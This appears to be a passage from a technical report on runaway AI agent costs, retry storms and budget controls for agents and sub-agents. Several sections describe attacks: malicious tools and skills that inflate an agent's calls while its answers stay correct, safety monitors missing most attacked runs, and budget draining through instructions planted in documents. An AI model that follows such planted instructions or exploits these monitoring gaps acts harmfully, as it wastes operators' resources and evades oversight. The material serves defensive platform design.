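Both of these runs went wrong without an attacker, at very different speeds. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes the faster one, citing the *AI Risk and Resilience* report from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An accounting agent entered a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour, running up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupting live business transactions.

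Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, adds details that he attributes to the same report. The agent reconciled ledger anomalies for a financial-services company and could read and write to the billing databases. It encountered a corrupted empty value, its tool for formatting the record failed, and it kept trying to correct the problem. Churchill's account is second-hand and written to teach a lesson, and he runs a company that sells agent work. Still, the sequence he describes fits the most common type of loop that Hou and colleagues found, a retry with no limit.

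The figures imply an average of about $3.30 per call and more than four calls a second. An agent that waited for each answer before making the next call would have needed answers in under a quarter of a second. That would be very fast for calls this expensive, so the agent probably made many of them in parallel. If so, a limit of one call at a time would have slowed it considerably.

In the slower case, *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes what happened when Albergotti, a technology editor at Semafor, left a Codex agent running on his home computer during two weeks in Europe. He had asked it to revive an ambitious project, and it went over the same data again and again. His account automatically bought $5 of credit whenever the balance ran out, on some days more than 20 times, and he had never set a limit on these purchases. OpenAI billed him just under $500 and gave no refund.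 The explanation Codex generated was that it had taken the project's prompt, which it had written itself, "too literally". A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and the cause remains unclear.

Twenty purchases a day come to about $4 an hour. The accounting agent spent more than ten thousand times as fast. An alarm for sudden surges would have gone off within minutes for the accounting agent but never for Albergotti's, whose spending was unusual only in its total and duration. The $5 credit didn't cap that total, although it looked like a limit, because it renewed automatically.

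### Recognising an abnormal run

A correct final answer is poor evidence that a run was normal. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B correctly completed 98.1% of one set of tasks with benign tools and 96.2% with malicious ones, even though the malicious tools led it through the long sequence of calls the attacker intended. *OTora*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, describes attacks that also inflate an agent's reasoning or tool use while leaving its answers correct.

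Checking the text of a run doesn't reliably reveal an attack either. Zhou and colleagues asked the models to watch for suspicious behaviour in themselves, and gave the full record of each run to two models trained to judge safety. These monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. The long steps looked like a required part of using the tool, and they contained nothing offensive or dangerous. The same monitors often flagged an older attack that inserts irrelevant puzzles, so they could recognise text that was out of place.

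The useful signals are counts of model calls, tool calls and repair attempts, along with the time taken. Dong and Lu measure how far a run exceeds a matched normal run on each of these. Their Gemini example made nine more model calls and six more tool calls than normal, and took 56 seconds longer. A successful DeepSeek run, against a harder version of the skill, made six more model calls and two more tool calls, and took 24 seconds longer. These increases would not trip a general limit of fifty turns, and would stand out only against the usual figures for the same kind of task on the same model. If the clerk's question about a double payment normally takes 12 model calls, a run that takes 21 is worth checking even when the refund request it drafts is perfect.

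The list should also include cumulative input, since Gemini's output gave little indication of what the run had cost. It should include repeated calls to one tool with nearly the same arguments, which might have exposed Albergotti's agent on its first day. For runs with sub-agents, the platform should record how many agents have started and in how many layers. It should also record the files that remain after a run ends, because they reveal the slow accumulation that Luo and colleagues found, which token counts would not show.

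The gateway is a better place to collect these counts than the screen. Dong and Lu explain that a chat window may display every tool call, but a terminal may show only short progress messages, and their malicious skill told the agent what to write in them. A scheduled run may show the user nothing. Gateway records cover all three cases if every call passes through the gateway.

No one has shown how well such counts separate bad runs from good ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing runs with normal behaviour but did not test a detector that does this, and Dong and Lu measured the signals but not false alarms. Difficult but legitimate tasks also involve more calls, more time and more repetition. An unusual count is a good reason to pause a run and ask its owner about it, but it is weak evidence that someone has attacked the platform.

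## Limiting retries and mass reconnections

A platform can be flooded even when every run is normal. If a shared service fails for a minute, all the agents that depend on it may retry their calls, and the retries can keep the service overloaded long after the original fault has ended.

### How retries multiply

Suppose the accounts clerk's agent queries the payment ledger. The agent's program sends the query to the gateway, the gateway passes it to a client library, and the library contacts the ledger. Each of these three layers retries three times after a failure. If the ledger is down, the library makes four attempts and reports an error to the gateway. The gateway tries three more times, and each try causes another four attempts, which makes 16. The agent's program then repeats the whole sequence three more times, so the ledger receives 64 attempts for a single query. In general, r retries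 at each of k layers can turn one request into

(1 + r)^k attempts

The model may add a fourth layer of retries by querying the ledger again after it receives an error message. This layer doesn't appear in any settings file. If the model queries again three times, the total is 256.

A request reaches the maximum number of attempts, n, only if every earlier attempt fails. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the average number of attempts per request is (1 − p^n) ÷ (1 − p).

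| Share of attempts that fail | Average attempts, retries at one layer | Average attempts, retries at three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 10 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

The two designs differ sixteenfold in a complete outage, but a test with occasional errors would show almost no difference between them. The simplest remedy is to let only one layer retry and have the others pass the error upward. Timeouts also have to be coordinated across layers. If the gateway times out after 10 seconds while the library is still retrying, the gateway's next attempt starts a second set of retries alongside the first.

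### Overload that outlasts its cause

Bronson and colleagues drew on failures at Facebook to describe overloads that persist after their trigger has gone, which they called metastable failures (*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, 2021).

The example platform can serve 20 calls a second and normally receives 14. Suppose it stops for one minute while new calls keep arriving, and each caller gives up after 30 seconds and tries again, up to three times. When service returns, 1,260 calls are waiting: 840 originals and 420 retries. A new call waits 63 seconds, so its caller gives up before the answer comes. While the platform works through these abandoned calls, callers keep retrying. Soon 56 calls arrive every second, because each of the 14 original calls per second is sent four times.

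The platform is now fully busy but does almost no useful work. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes the same condition for a single server in a retry storm. Without retries, the platform would have started answering new calls in time again about a minute after service returned.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for the load below which this can't happen. The safe limit is normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which retries and similar effects can multiply the load. If overload also reduces capacity, for example because memory management takes more processor time, the limit is divided by that factor too. Three retries multiply the load by at most four, so the example platform is safe only below 20 ÷ 4 = 5 calls a second, and if retries were unlimited, no load would be safe. At 14 calls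 a second, the platform is in what the paper calls a vulnerable state, in which it works well until a large enough shock arrives.

Operators often accept this vulnerability because avoiding it is expensive. To avoid it, the example platform would need capacity for more than 56 calls a second, nearly three times what it has. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service take 3,000 a second, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle. An agent platform has a similar weakness if it buys only enough capacity for cached prompts.

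Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of these failures, and one outage lasted over three days. Engineers recovered from more than half of the failures by cutting the load directly. Some reports lacked detail, so a few of these classifications are judgements. Companies also tend to publish reports only on severe failures, so the survey is good evidence that retries prolong serious outages, but it can't show how often retries do harm. The incidents come from conventional cloud and web services rather than agent platforms.

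Researchers have since tried to predict these failures. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing models, simulators and service emulators to find the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) sketches a simpler model for the same purpose. Both are short workshop papers. An engineer needs only the capacity, ordinary load and retry settings for a first estimate.

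### When every agent reconnects at once

A mass reconnection can overload a service within seconds. Suppose 50,000 agents lose their connections and have to log in again through a service that can handle 500 requests a second. Its operators plan to run it at 350 to leave a margin. If all the agents reconnect within 10 seconds, 5,000 requests arrive every second. The safe window is much longer:

safe window = agents ÷ planned rate = 50,000 ÷ 350 ≈ 143 seconds

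This is a minimum because other users also need to log in. If they send 100 requests a second, only 250 a second remain for the returning agents, and the window grows to 200 seconds.

In the ten-second case, the queue grows by 4,500 requests every second. An agent that arrives 1.1 seconds after the start faces a ten-second wait. If agents give up and retry after ten seconds, about 44,000 of the 50,000 will do so. Even if none of them retry, an operator who logs in to stop a run could wait up to 90 seconds. The restart of Cloudflare's Tenant Service caused a surge of this kind.

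### Amazon's outage of October 2025

A system at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, overloaded itself in a similar way while recovering. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the timeline in US Pacific time.

At 11:48 pm on 19 October, a fault removed every network address for the main entry point to AWS's DynamoDB database service in the Northern Virginia region. Two copies of an automated program were updating the addresses at the same time. One was running late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set because it was out of date. Customers and AWS's own services could no longer open connections to DynamoDB.

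One of those services was DropletWorkflow Manager (DWFM), which manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. DWFM holds a lease on each server and maintains it by checking the server every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so they failed, and leases gradually ran out over the next two and a half hours. Existing virtual machines kept running, but a server without a lease couldn't accept new ones.

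DynamoDB came back at 2:25 am, and DWFM began to re-establish leases across the whole fleet. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and DWFM queued more work to retry them. AWS describes this as congestive collapse, because the system could no longer make any progress. Engineers had no recovery procedure for it. After trying several other steps, they limited incoming work at 4:14 am and began restarting selected DWFM machines. The restarts emptied the queues and shortened processing times, which allowed DWFM to establish leases with every server by 5:28 am.

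New virtual machines began to launch again, but the delayed work then reached Network Manager, the system that distributes their network settings. From 6:21 am it fell behind, and new machines started without working connections. Health checks on AWS's load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, alternated between failing and passing for machines whose settings hadn't arrived. The system therefore kept removing healthy machines and putting them back, which overloaded the health-check system. At 9:36 am engineers switched off automatic failover, which brought the healthy machines back into service.

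Network delays returned to normal at 10:36 am. Engineers started to relax the limits on requests at 11:23 am, and EC2 had fully recovered by 1:50 pm, more than eleven hours after the database.

DWFM's collapse fits the definition of a metastable failure because the database was working but the queue made no progress until engineers intervened. Network Manager's problem looks more like an ordinary backlog. Waiting can clear a backlog but not a collapse, so operators should track how much useful work the system completes rather than how busy it is.

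The outage also affected the tools used to manage AWS services. Some customers had trouble signing in to the AWS management console for about an hour and a half, and AWS had to repair some of its internal tools before it could continue the recovery.

Restarting DWFM was a reasonable way to empty its queues because DWFM could recreate the lease requests. An agent platform's queues may also hold stop requests and audit records, which nothing will recreate, so its restart procedure has to save those first. AWS planned to add tests of DWFM's recovery at scale and to limit incoming work in its network system according to queue length.

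### Controls and their limits

Random delays are the simplest control. If each agent logs in at a random moment within the 143-second window, logins arrive at about 350 a second. A fixed delay would only postpone the whole surge.

Many programs use exponential backoff, which doubles the waiting time after each failure, usually with some randomness. An agent might pick a random moment within one second for its first attempt, within two seconds for the next, and then within four. This starts much too fast for a mass reconnection, because all 50,000 agents would make their first attempt within one second, and the window wouldn't reach 128 seconds until the eighth attempt. The first window therefore has to be wide enough to spread out the reconnections without any doubling.

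Backoff also leaves the total number of retries unchanged. If 14 new calls arrive every second and each makes four attempts, the platform receives an average of 56 attempts a second, whether they are one second or one minute apart. Spacing them out helps with a short fault, because the service may have recovered by the time of a later attempt, but it can't by itself end an overload that retries sustain.

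A retry budget does limit the total by allowing retries only up to a set share of ordinary calls. With a budget of 10%, retries can multiply the load by at most 1.1. The example platform's safe load is then 20 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 18 calls a second, above its ordinary 14. After the one-minute stoppage, the platform would again start answering new calls in time within about a minute and a half. But during a brief fault, some requests will fail that would have succeeded with another retry.

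The gateway should enforce this budget. An agent that makes twelve calls makes too few for a 10% limit to work, and it can't count other agents' retries. The gateway also has to recognise retries initiated by the model, which otherwise look like new tool calls. It could count a call as a retry if a call to the same tool with nearly the same arguments has just failed in the same run.

Circuit breakers can also protect a failing service from its callers. After a set number of failures, the breaker refuses further calls immediately for, say, 30 seconds. It then lets one trial call through and resumes normal traffic if that call succeeds. But if each of 50,000 agents has its own breaker, they may all send their trial calls at once. One shared breaker at the gateway avoids this, but if it covers every call to the model service, it will cut off safety checks when ordinary agent calls fail. Protective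 functions therefore need their own breakers.

The service can estimate how many agents are waiting, which individual agents can't, so it can include a retry time in each refusal and vary that time between agents. HTTP, the protocol that web services use, has a standard field for this called Retry-After. The method depends on callers waiting as instructed and on refusals using far fewer computing resources than logins, so the service should refuse excess requests before it checks passwords or tokens. The gateway needs a separate limit for callers that retry too early.

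After a fault, a platform can readmit agents at a controlled rate and raise that rate only while waiting times stay short. AWS took almost two and a half hours to remove its last limits on EC2.

Admission control should count expected tokens as well as logins, because each returning agent soon calls the model, and a platform that counts only logins can readmit agents too quickly. In the earlier example of a growing prompt, an agent at turn fifty sends 108,000 tokens. If 50,000 such agents return, their first calls contain 5.4 billion tokens, and the model service may have to process all of them as new if its prompt cache expired during the outage. A platform that stores each conversation can let an agent resume by sending only an identifier and the latest 2,000 tokens. This reduces the text sent to 100 million tokens, but it reduces the model's work only if the service still has the saved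 computation.

### Reconnection in MCP and A2A

The July 2026 revision of MCP made it easier to reconnect but removed a way to save work in progress. Under the previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), a server could number the messages in its response, and a client that lost the connection could report the last number it received and resume from that point. *Support SSE polling via server-side disconnect* (Hefner, 2025) extended this so that a server could close the connection during a long computation and have the client reconnect later.

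The new revision drops this feature. According to the changelog from the Model Context Protocol (2026), a broken response stream loses the request in progress, and the client must send it again with a new ID. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* also requires the server to treat a closed stream as a cancellation and advises it to stop the work as soon as practical. If a network fault breaks 10,000 tool calls at once, clients may therefore restart all of them.

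The changelog sets no delay before they do so, so it is up to developers to add random delays. The server also can't recognise a repeated request from its new ID. If the first call sent the clerk's refund request just before the connection broke, the second call may send it again. A tool that changes records should therefore accept an identifier for the action itself, which stays the same across retries.

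In return, clients no longer need an opening handshake or a session tied to one server. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, any server instance can now handle any request, so returning clients can spread across all instances. A tool that needs to keep information between calls can give the agent an identifier to include in the next call.

The Model Context Protocol has an optional extension called Tasks, which lets a server return a task identifier while a long job continues. The client then asks for the result at intervals, and the protocol's implementation guide recommends storing the identifier so that the client can resume after a crash. The server can suggest the interval and change it while the task runs, and clients are supposed to follow the suggestion but don't have to. If clients check 50,000 tasks every 5 seconds, they make 10,000 requests a second.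 Increasing the interval to 143 seconds reduces that to about 350.

Clients can also subscribe to notices of changes, such as a new list of tools. The Python library in the Model Context Protocol's *subscriptions* reference doesn't automatically reopen a dropped subscription or resend missed notices. A client that reopens one has to fetch the current information again, so one reconnection can cause several requests. The Ruby library, described in the Model Context Protocol's *Notification Subscriptions*, allows 1,000 open subscriptions by default and sends a signal every 15 seconds so that dropped connections free their slots. Until then, dropped connections may occupy slots that returning clients need.

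Agentic Portal's *Streaming and Asynchronous Operations for Long-Running Tasks* explains that A2A (Agent2Agent), a standard agents use to give each other tasks, has a SubscribeToTask command for rejoining a task that is still active. An earlier version of A2A's documentation let implementers decide whether to resend missed updates.

Products differ in how they handle a broken connection. In Clix, the command returns the task's latest known state and then closes the stream. The messaging product KubeMQ can't resume a dropped stream, and according to its documentation, an automatic reconnection starts a new request. The same network fault could therefore cause a lightweight status lookup on one platform and a second copy of the work on another. KubeMQ recommends checking a task's status, if the agent supports this, before opening a new stream, and designing agents so that a repeated request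 does no harm.

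## Setting budgets that runs and sub-agents cannot exceed

Retry limits and admission control slow incoming work, but a single run can obey both and still use unlimited resources. A budget limits the total resources that a request and all the work it triggers can use. Enforcing it is difficult because several agents may draw on it at the same time, the exact usage of a call is unknown until it finishes, and a crash can leave it unclear whether a call happened.

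### Why bills, alerts and request limits don't bound a run

Companies usually control model spending with a monthly cap on an API key or a team. In its account of TokenOps, a system it built to control the cost of agent runs, Microsoft objects that the total such a cap relies on is known only after the expensive run has finished. Even a cap that worked instantly would limit spending per month rather than per run, so the accounting agent that spent $50,000 in under an hour would have stayed within a monthly cap of $100,000. Alerts depend on how quickly somebody responds. That agent spent more than $800 a minute, so a ten-minute response would have cost over $8,000.

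A limit on each request does not limit the number of requests. A gateway that tracks spending by API key can't identify which calls belong to the same run, especially when the run uses several keys, model providers or processes. TokenOps attaches an identifier to the run, sends it with every call, and counts all the calls against one budget. Microsoft says gateways such as LiteLLM lack this, but concedes that LiteLLM's team budgets can stop a loop whose calls all use the team's key. It also lists LiteLLM documentation on budgets for agent sessions among its references, so the difference may be smaller than it suggests.

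Giving agents the same run identifier doesn't keep them within a shared budget unless they also share one count of spending. In Microsoft's tests, a research agent and a summarising agent ran in separate processes under one run with a $2 budget. Each process kept its own counter, starting at zero, so together the agents could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft's engineers moved the count to a ledger that both agents read and write.

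The budget check also has to come before the call. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets from the public issue trackers of 21 projects. Khan then tested five common controls on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of two cents. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 trials. Three of them limited the number of steps or turns, which is a poor measure of cost. The other two, a spending monitor and the LiteLLM proxy, tracked spending but updated the total only after each call returned, so they always let through one call too many. Khan's own tool reserved the highest possible cost before each call and never exceeded the cap.

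One extra call matters little when a single agent has a $5 budget, but if 64 agents share that budget, each may have a call in progress when the money runs out. A single call can also be large. In one of the 50 trials in *Agent Contracts* (2026), an agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 tokens before the system halted it.

### What to limit, and at which level

A token budget limits the load on the model service, and a spending budget limits the bill. Neither limits what an agent does to the outside world, since sending 500 emails may take very few tokens. A run therefore also needs limits on tool calls and on irreversible actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six ceilings for a chain of agents: the depth of delegation, computing cost, irreversible effects, the total damage the agents could do, the sensitivity of the data, and the mixing of separate domains. The ceilings can only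 fall as work passes down the chain. Each quantity must be tracked separately, because otherwise an agent could trade unused tokens for permission to make another payment.

Limits at different levels catch different failures.

| Level | Typical limits | What they stop | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | Reply length, size of tool results, timeout | One very long or slow call | Any number of short calls |
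| Agent | Tokens, turns, tool calls | One agent in a loop | New agents that start with fresh limits |
| Run | Total tokens or money, number of agents, depth, deadline | Loops and fan-out from one request | Many runs at once |
| User or trigger | Daily total, number of simultaneous runs | A stolen credential, or a mailbox that starts too many runs | A bad tool that affects many users |
| Organisation | Daily and monthly totals | An unlimited bill | One team using up everyone else's share |

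A call should proceed only if it fits within the budget at every level. The gateway has to reserve the call's cost at all levels or none, since a partial reservation would lock up money for a call that never happens. A limit must also not renew automatically, as Albergotti's $5 credit did.

### Taking a child's allowance out of its parent's

When an agent starts a sub-agent, the platform has to decide where the sub-agent's budget comes from. If it copies the parent's limit, fan-out creates new money. With a limit of 600,000 tokens, the tree of 73 agents described earlier could spend 73 × 600,000 = 43.8 million. The safe rule is to subtract each child's allowance from what the parent has left:

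available to the parent = its budget − its own spending − allowances held by its children

If a parent agent with 600,000 tokens has spent 100,000 and gives four children 100,000 each, it has 100,000 left. The children divide their allowances in the same way, so the whole tree cannot spend more than 600,000. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this by working up from the agents that have no children. The proof also covers retries if they draw on the same pool.

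Implementations differ in what happens to unused budget. In *L3M* (2026), a parent lends its child an allowance, and the system refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining balance. The parent gets the loan back when the child is retired. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, also deducts the child's allowance from the parent's, but an early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 tokens could give a child −50 and end up with 150. The next version fixed this, and any platform that divides budgets should test for it.

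Returning a worker's allowance to the pool after a timeout is risky. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give the example of a coordinator that has a budget of two paid actions and assigns one to each of two workers. Worker B uses its allowance. Worker A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the coordinator assumes that A has failed and returns its allowance to the pool. B spends that too. Then A's payment goes through, and the run has made three payments on a budget of two.

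A lost reply looks exactly like a payment that never happened, so a longer timeout doesn't solve this. Zhu and Wang keep the amount charged against the budget until the receiving service proves either that the action took place or that it never can, so some money may stay locked forever. They support the design with proofs, automated checks of a small model, and crash tests on two processes. These are good evidence for the logic but don't show how often money would get stuck on a busy platform.

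The platform can either divide the budget among agents in advance or let them draw on a common pool. Khan compared the two approaches by starting three sub-agents at once, each of which tried to make one call. The platform estimated that each call would cost 31 thousandths of a cent, but each actually cost 23.

| Arrangement | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 |
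| Common pool, each call reserved under a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Without a lock, all three agents checked the balance before any had recorded its spending, so all three calls went ahead. When the 60 units were split equally, each agent had 20, which was less than the estimated cost of its call, so none of them did any work even though the full budget would have covered two calls. Khan got the same result in all 30 runs of each arrangement, but the settings made the runs nearly identical, so this demonstrates the mechanism rather than measuring how often it occurs.

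A common pool uses the money better than fixed shares, but every call depends on the ledger, which becomes another service that a flood can overload. By default, TokenOps avoids this by checking a local copy of the balance and updating the shared one after each call. If eight agents each spend up to $0.20 before their copies are synchronized, the run can exceed its budget by up to $1.60. Fixed shares also avoid the delay, and Zhu and Wang show that an agent cut off from the ledger can safely spend only money that belongs to it alone. A reasonable compromise is to give each sub-agent enough for a few worst-case calls and let it request more.

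### Capping depth and the number of live agents

A shared budget limits how many tokens a tree of agents can use and, indirectly, how large the tree can grow. If every live agent must hold at least 20,000 tokens, a run with 600,000 can have at most 30 at a time. That may still be too many for the machines, because waiting agents use few tokens but occupy memory and connections. Agents that finish early also return their unused tokens, which the run can use to start others. A platform therefore needs separate caps on depth, the number of live agents and the total number started.

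Common products set very different defaults. According to OpenAI, Codex allows six open agent threads and one layer of sub-agents. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists the defaults for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as 20 concurrent sub-agents and three layers. But a resumed sub-agent takes a slot even when all 20 are in use, and one of the product's modes doesn't enforce the limit.

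OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes limits of five layers of sub-agents and five active children per agent. Those limits alone would allow 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,906 live agents. OpenClaw also limits concurrent child runs to eight, but this limit applies separately to each agent that starts others, so it doesn't cap the total. An engineer who reads "five children" and "eight concurrent runs" in a settings file could easily expect far fewer agents.

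A cap on sub-agents has to apply wherever agents can start. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), the parent agent writes a script that starts sub-agents in parallel, and the script may start as many as the workload needs. The model provider's limit on tool calls per turn doesn't cap their number, because running the script is a single tool call. The service that creates agents can count them reliably only if scripts also have to go through it. As a second check, the gateway can refuse model calls from any agent that this service hasn't registered.

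### Bounded Autonomy, step by step

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a design called BA-Agent. Before work begins, a trusted program called the Host divides each task into subtasks and fixes their sequence. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but can't add new ones. When the agent finishes a subtask, the Host checks the result against the business's records, such as the status of an order, before unlocking the next.

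Each subtask receives one grant of tokens. To set the amount, the Host uses records of normal runs to find the smallest starting balance that would have let each past subtask finish:

required balance = the highest value, over all calls, of (tokens already spent + the most the next call could use)

The method bases each grant on roughly the 95th percentile of these figures, counting only the most demanding subtask in each task, plus a correction for harder cases and a 2% margin. If the subtask's first call alone could use more than this, the grant is based on that call instead. The ledger permanently records which subtasks have received grants, so retrying, restarting or renaming the agent can't produce a second one. One weakness is that an easy subtask receives the same reference amount as a hard one in the same field, which leaves an attacker room to waste tokens.

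Every model call then goes through four stages at the gateway:

1. **Reserve.** The gateway counts the tokens in the prompt, adds the longest reply the model may write, and sets that amount aside. If the balance is too small, the call doesn't go ahead.
2. **Dispatch.** The gateway records that it is about to send the call, then sends it. If a crash leaves the outcome unknown, the reservation stays in place and the gateway doesn't blindly send the call again.
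3. **Settle.** The gateway charges the tokens actually used, even if the call failed, and returns the rest to the account they came from.
4. **Release.** The gateway checks for unexpected side effects before it passes the result to the agent.

Tool calls follow the same stages, but they don't use the token ledger unless the model reads their output. Separate limits apply to their number, duration and output size. In the experiments, a run could make at most 100 model calls and 400 tool calls.

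At any moment, every token in the run's total allowance H belongs to exactly one of five categories:

H = settled + in flight + subtask accounts + unallocated + recovery pool

The recovery pool supplies tokens for attempts to rescue a subtask that has run out of tokens, become stuck or suffered a temporary fault. Chen and colleagues give it 10% of H and allow three attempts per run, one at a time. Only unused reservations can refill the pool, even if an attempt succeeds, so an attacker cannot obtain more tokens by causing failures. Before an attempt starts, the Host must determine what happened to any action already under way. It then rebuilds the agent's context from trusted records, leaving out the material it had withheld.

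### A worked ledger

Suppose the accounts clerk's run has 200,000 tokens. The Host puts 20,000 in the recovery pool and later grants 60,000 to the subtask of finding the double payment. The table shows amounts in thousands of tokens, and each row adds up to 200.

| Step | Settled | In flight | Subtask account | Unallocated | Recovery pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 | 20 |
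| 2. The subtask receives its grant | 0 | 0 | 60 | 120 | 20 |
| 3. The first call reserves 18 | 0 | 18 | 42 | 120 | 20 |
| 4. It settles at 11 | 11 | 0 | 49 | 120 | 20 |
| 5. Two more calls settle at 12 each | 35 | 0 | 25 | 120 | 20 |
| 6. Call A reserves 16, and call B doesn't fit | 35 | 16 | 9 | 120 | 20 |
| 7. Call A settles at 9 | 44 | 0 | 16 | 120 | 20 |
| 8. Call B tries again and reserves 16 | 44 | 16 | 0 | 120 | 20 |
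| 9. Call B settles at 9 | 53 | 0 | 7 | 120 | 20 |
| 10. The Host verifies the subtask | 53 | 0 | 0 | 127 | 20 |

At step 6, the agent asks for summaries of two letters at once. Each call could use 16,000 tokens, and the account holds 25,000. If the gateway checked the balance for both calls before reserving tokens for either, both would pass, and together they could use 32,000. To prevent this, the gateway checks the balance and reserves the tokens in one indivisible operation, so only 9,000 tokens remain when it checks the second call.

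The two calls actually use 18,000 tokens, well within the balance, and both would have succeeded if made one after the other. *Bounded Autonomy* assumes sequential calls when it sets grants, so an agent that makes calls in parallel can run out of credit without using more tokens than expected. A platform that allows parallel calls should calculate its grants from parallel runs.

Step 8 also assumes that the gateway lets call B retry. If the gateway instead treats the refusal as an exhausted budget, the subtask freezes and needs one of the run's three recovery attempts. If the first recovery call reserves 16,000 tokens and uses 9,000, the pool has 11,000 left and can't cover another 16,000-token reservation. Recovery then ends, even though 120,000 unallocated tokens remain.

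### How well the reservations hold

Reserving the most a call could use prevents overspending only if the estimate is a true maximum. Khan warns that some providers bill for hidden reasoning that the limit on reply length doesn't cover. For such models, the platform needs a separate limit on reasoning, or its reservations may be too small. In *Bounded Autonomy*, a call that uses more than its reservation ends the run, but only after the extra tokens have been used.

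Cautious estimates can also block calls that the budget could cover. Khan's default method reserved an average of 6.2 times what calls actually cost. In a test with a five-cent budget and 40 tasks, his tool completed 22 tasks and refused the other 18 after spending just over four cents. The remaining money would have paid for about five more calls at the average price, but it was too little for another reservation. Counting tokens exactly nearly eliminated the excess but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

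### Tests of Bounded Autonomy

Chen and colleagues tested BA-Agent on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer. The test set contains 127 tasks from airlines, retail, telecoms and banking, plus a small practice domain. They ran the tests with two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The baseline, DAG-Agent, used the same models, tools and fixed subtasks but had no verified progress, token grants, gateway enforcement or recovery.

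Without an attack, the budgets did little harm. With Qwen, both agents completed 76% of tasks, and BA-Agent used 0.2% more tokens. With DeepSeek, BA-Agent completed 86% of tasks, compared with 83% for the other agent, and used 1.4% fewer tokens. The table gives the Qwen results for the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Baseline tokens | BA-Agent tokens | Reduction | Success, baseline | Success, BA-Agent |
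|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four 128 KiB messages added to the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% | 43% |
| One tool result padded with 512 KiB of text | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points higher | 3 points lower |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% | 48% |

The results for padded tool output are impressive, and DeepSeek's reduction was similar, at about 74%. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the ledger, because BA-Agent also limits the size of tool results and Chen and colleagues didn't test that limit alone. A platform might get much of the benefit from a size limit, which is far easier to build than a ledger.

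The reduction under false errors was small, but there was little waste to prevent. The baseline used about 179,000 tokens without an attack and only 218,000 with four errors. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about a runaway loop like the accounting agent's, which made 15,000 calls. Both agents also had the same step and time limits, which would have stopped such a loop.

Under the heaviest context attack, BA-Agent's budget saved 62,000 tokens per task but reduced task completion by 14 percentage points, or about 18 of the 127 tasks. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a failed task does.

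The guarantee assumes that nobody compromises the Host or the gateway, that the agent has no other route to a model or tool, and that the provider counts tokens correctly and enforces the limit on replies. An agent with a command line and a stray API key would violate the second assumption. The design also requires a fixed set of subtasks whose results the Host can check, which suits refunds better than open-ended research. Both versions build on the benchmark's own agent rather than a tree of sub-agents, so the tests don't show how the ledger performs when many agents draw on it at once.

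### Budgets as a target

A budget prevents excessive spending by refusing work, which may be what an attacker wants. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of this danger. Under attack, BA-Agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with recovery switched on, but only 21% to 31% with it off. They used the same fixed payloads against both agents, so an attacker who tailored payloads to the budget might stop more work.

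A fixed cap has an advantage over a detector because, as *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) points out, the same limit applies to attacks and normal use, so an attacker can't get around it by making an attack look normal. But the cap also stops legitimate work that needs more than it allows, and an attacker who can add text to a tool's output can stop ordinary work by pushing it over the cap.

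A run that exhausts its own budget stops only its own task, but everyone's work stops if the organisation's budget runs out. If an organisation has 50 million tokens a day and each run may use 500,000, an attacker needs to exhaust only 100 runs, perhaps by planting instructions in a document that many agents read. Limiting the tokens available to each source of work reduces this risk. If runs started by incoming email may use at most a fifth of the daily total, an attack by email ends after 20 runs and leaves 40 million tokens for other work. A smaller run budget also helps because the attacker has to reach more runs.

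*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) calls this attack budget draining and describes it as a threat to availability rather than safety. That is true only if safety checks don't depend on the same budget, because otherwise draining it also disables the checks. In *Bounded Autonomy*, every model call draws on either a subtask's account or the recovery pool, so a safety check run by a second model would compete with the agent for tokens. The Host avoids this problem when it verifies results because it doesn't use a model.

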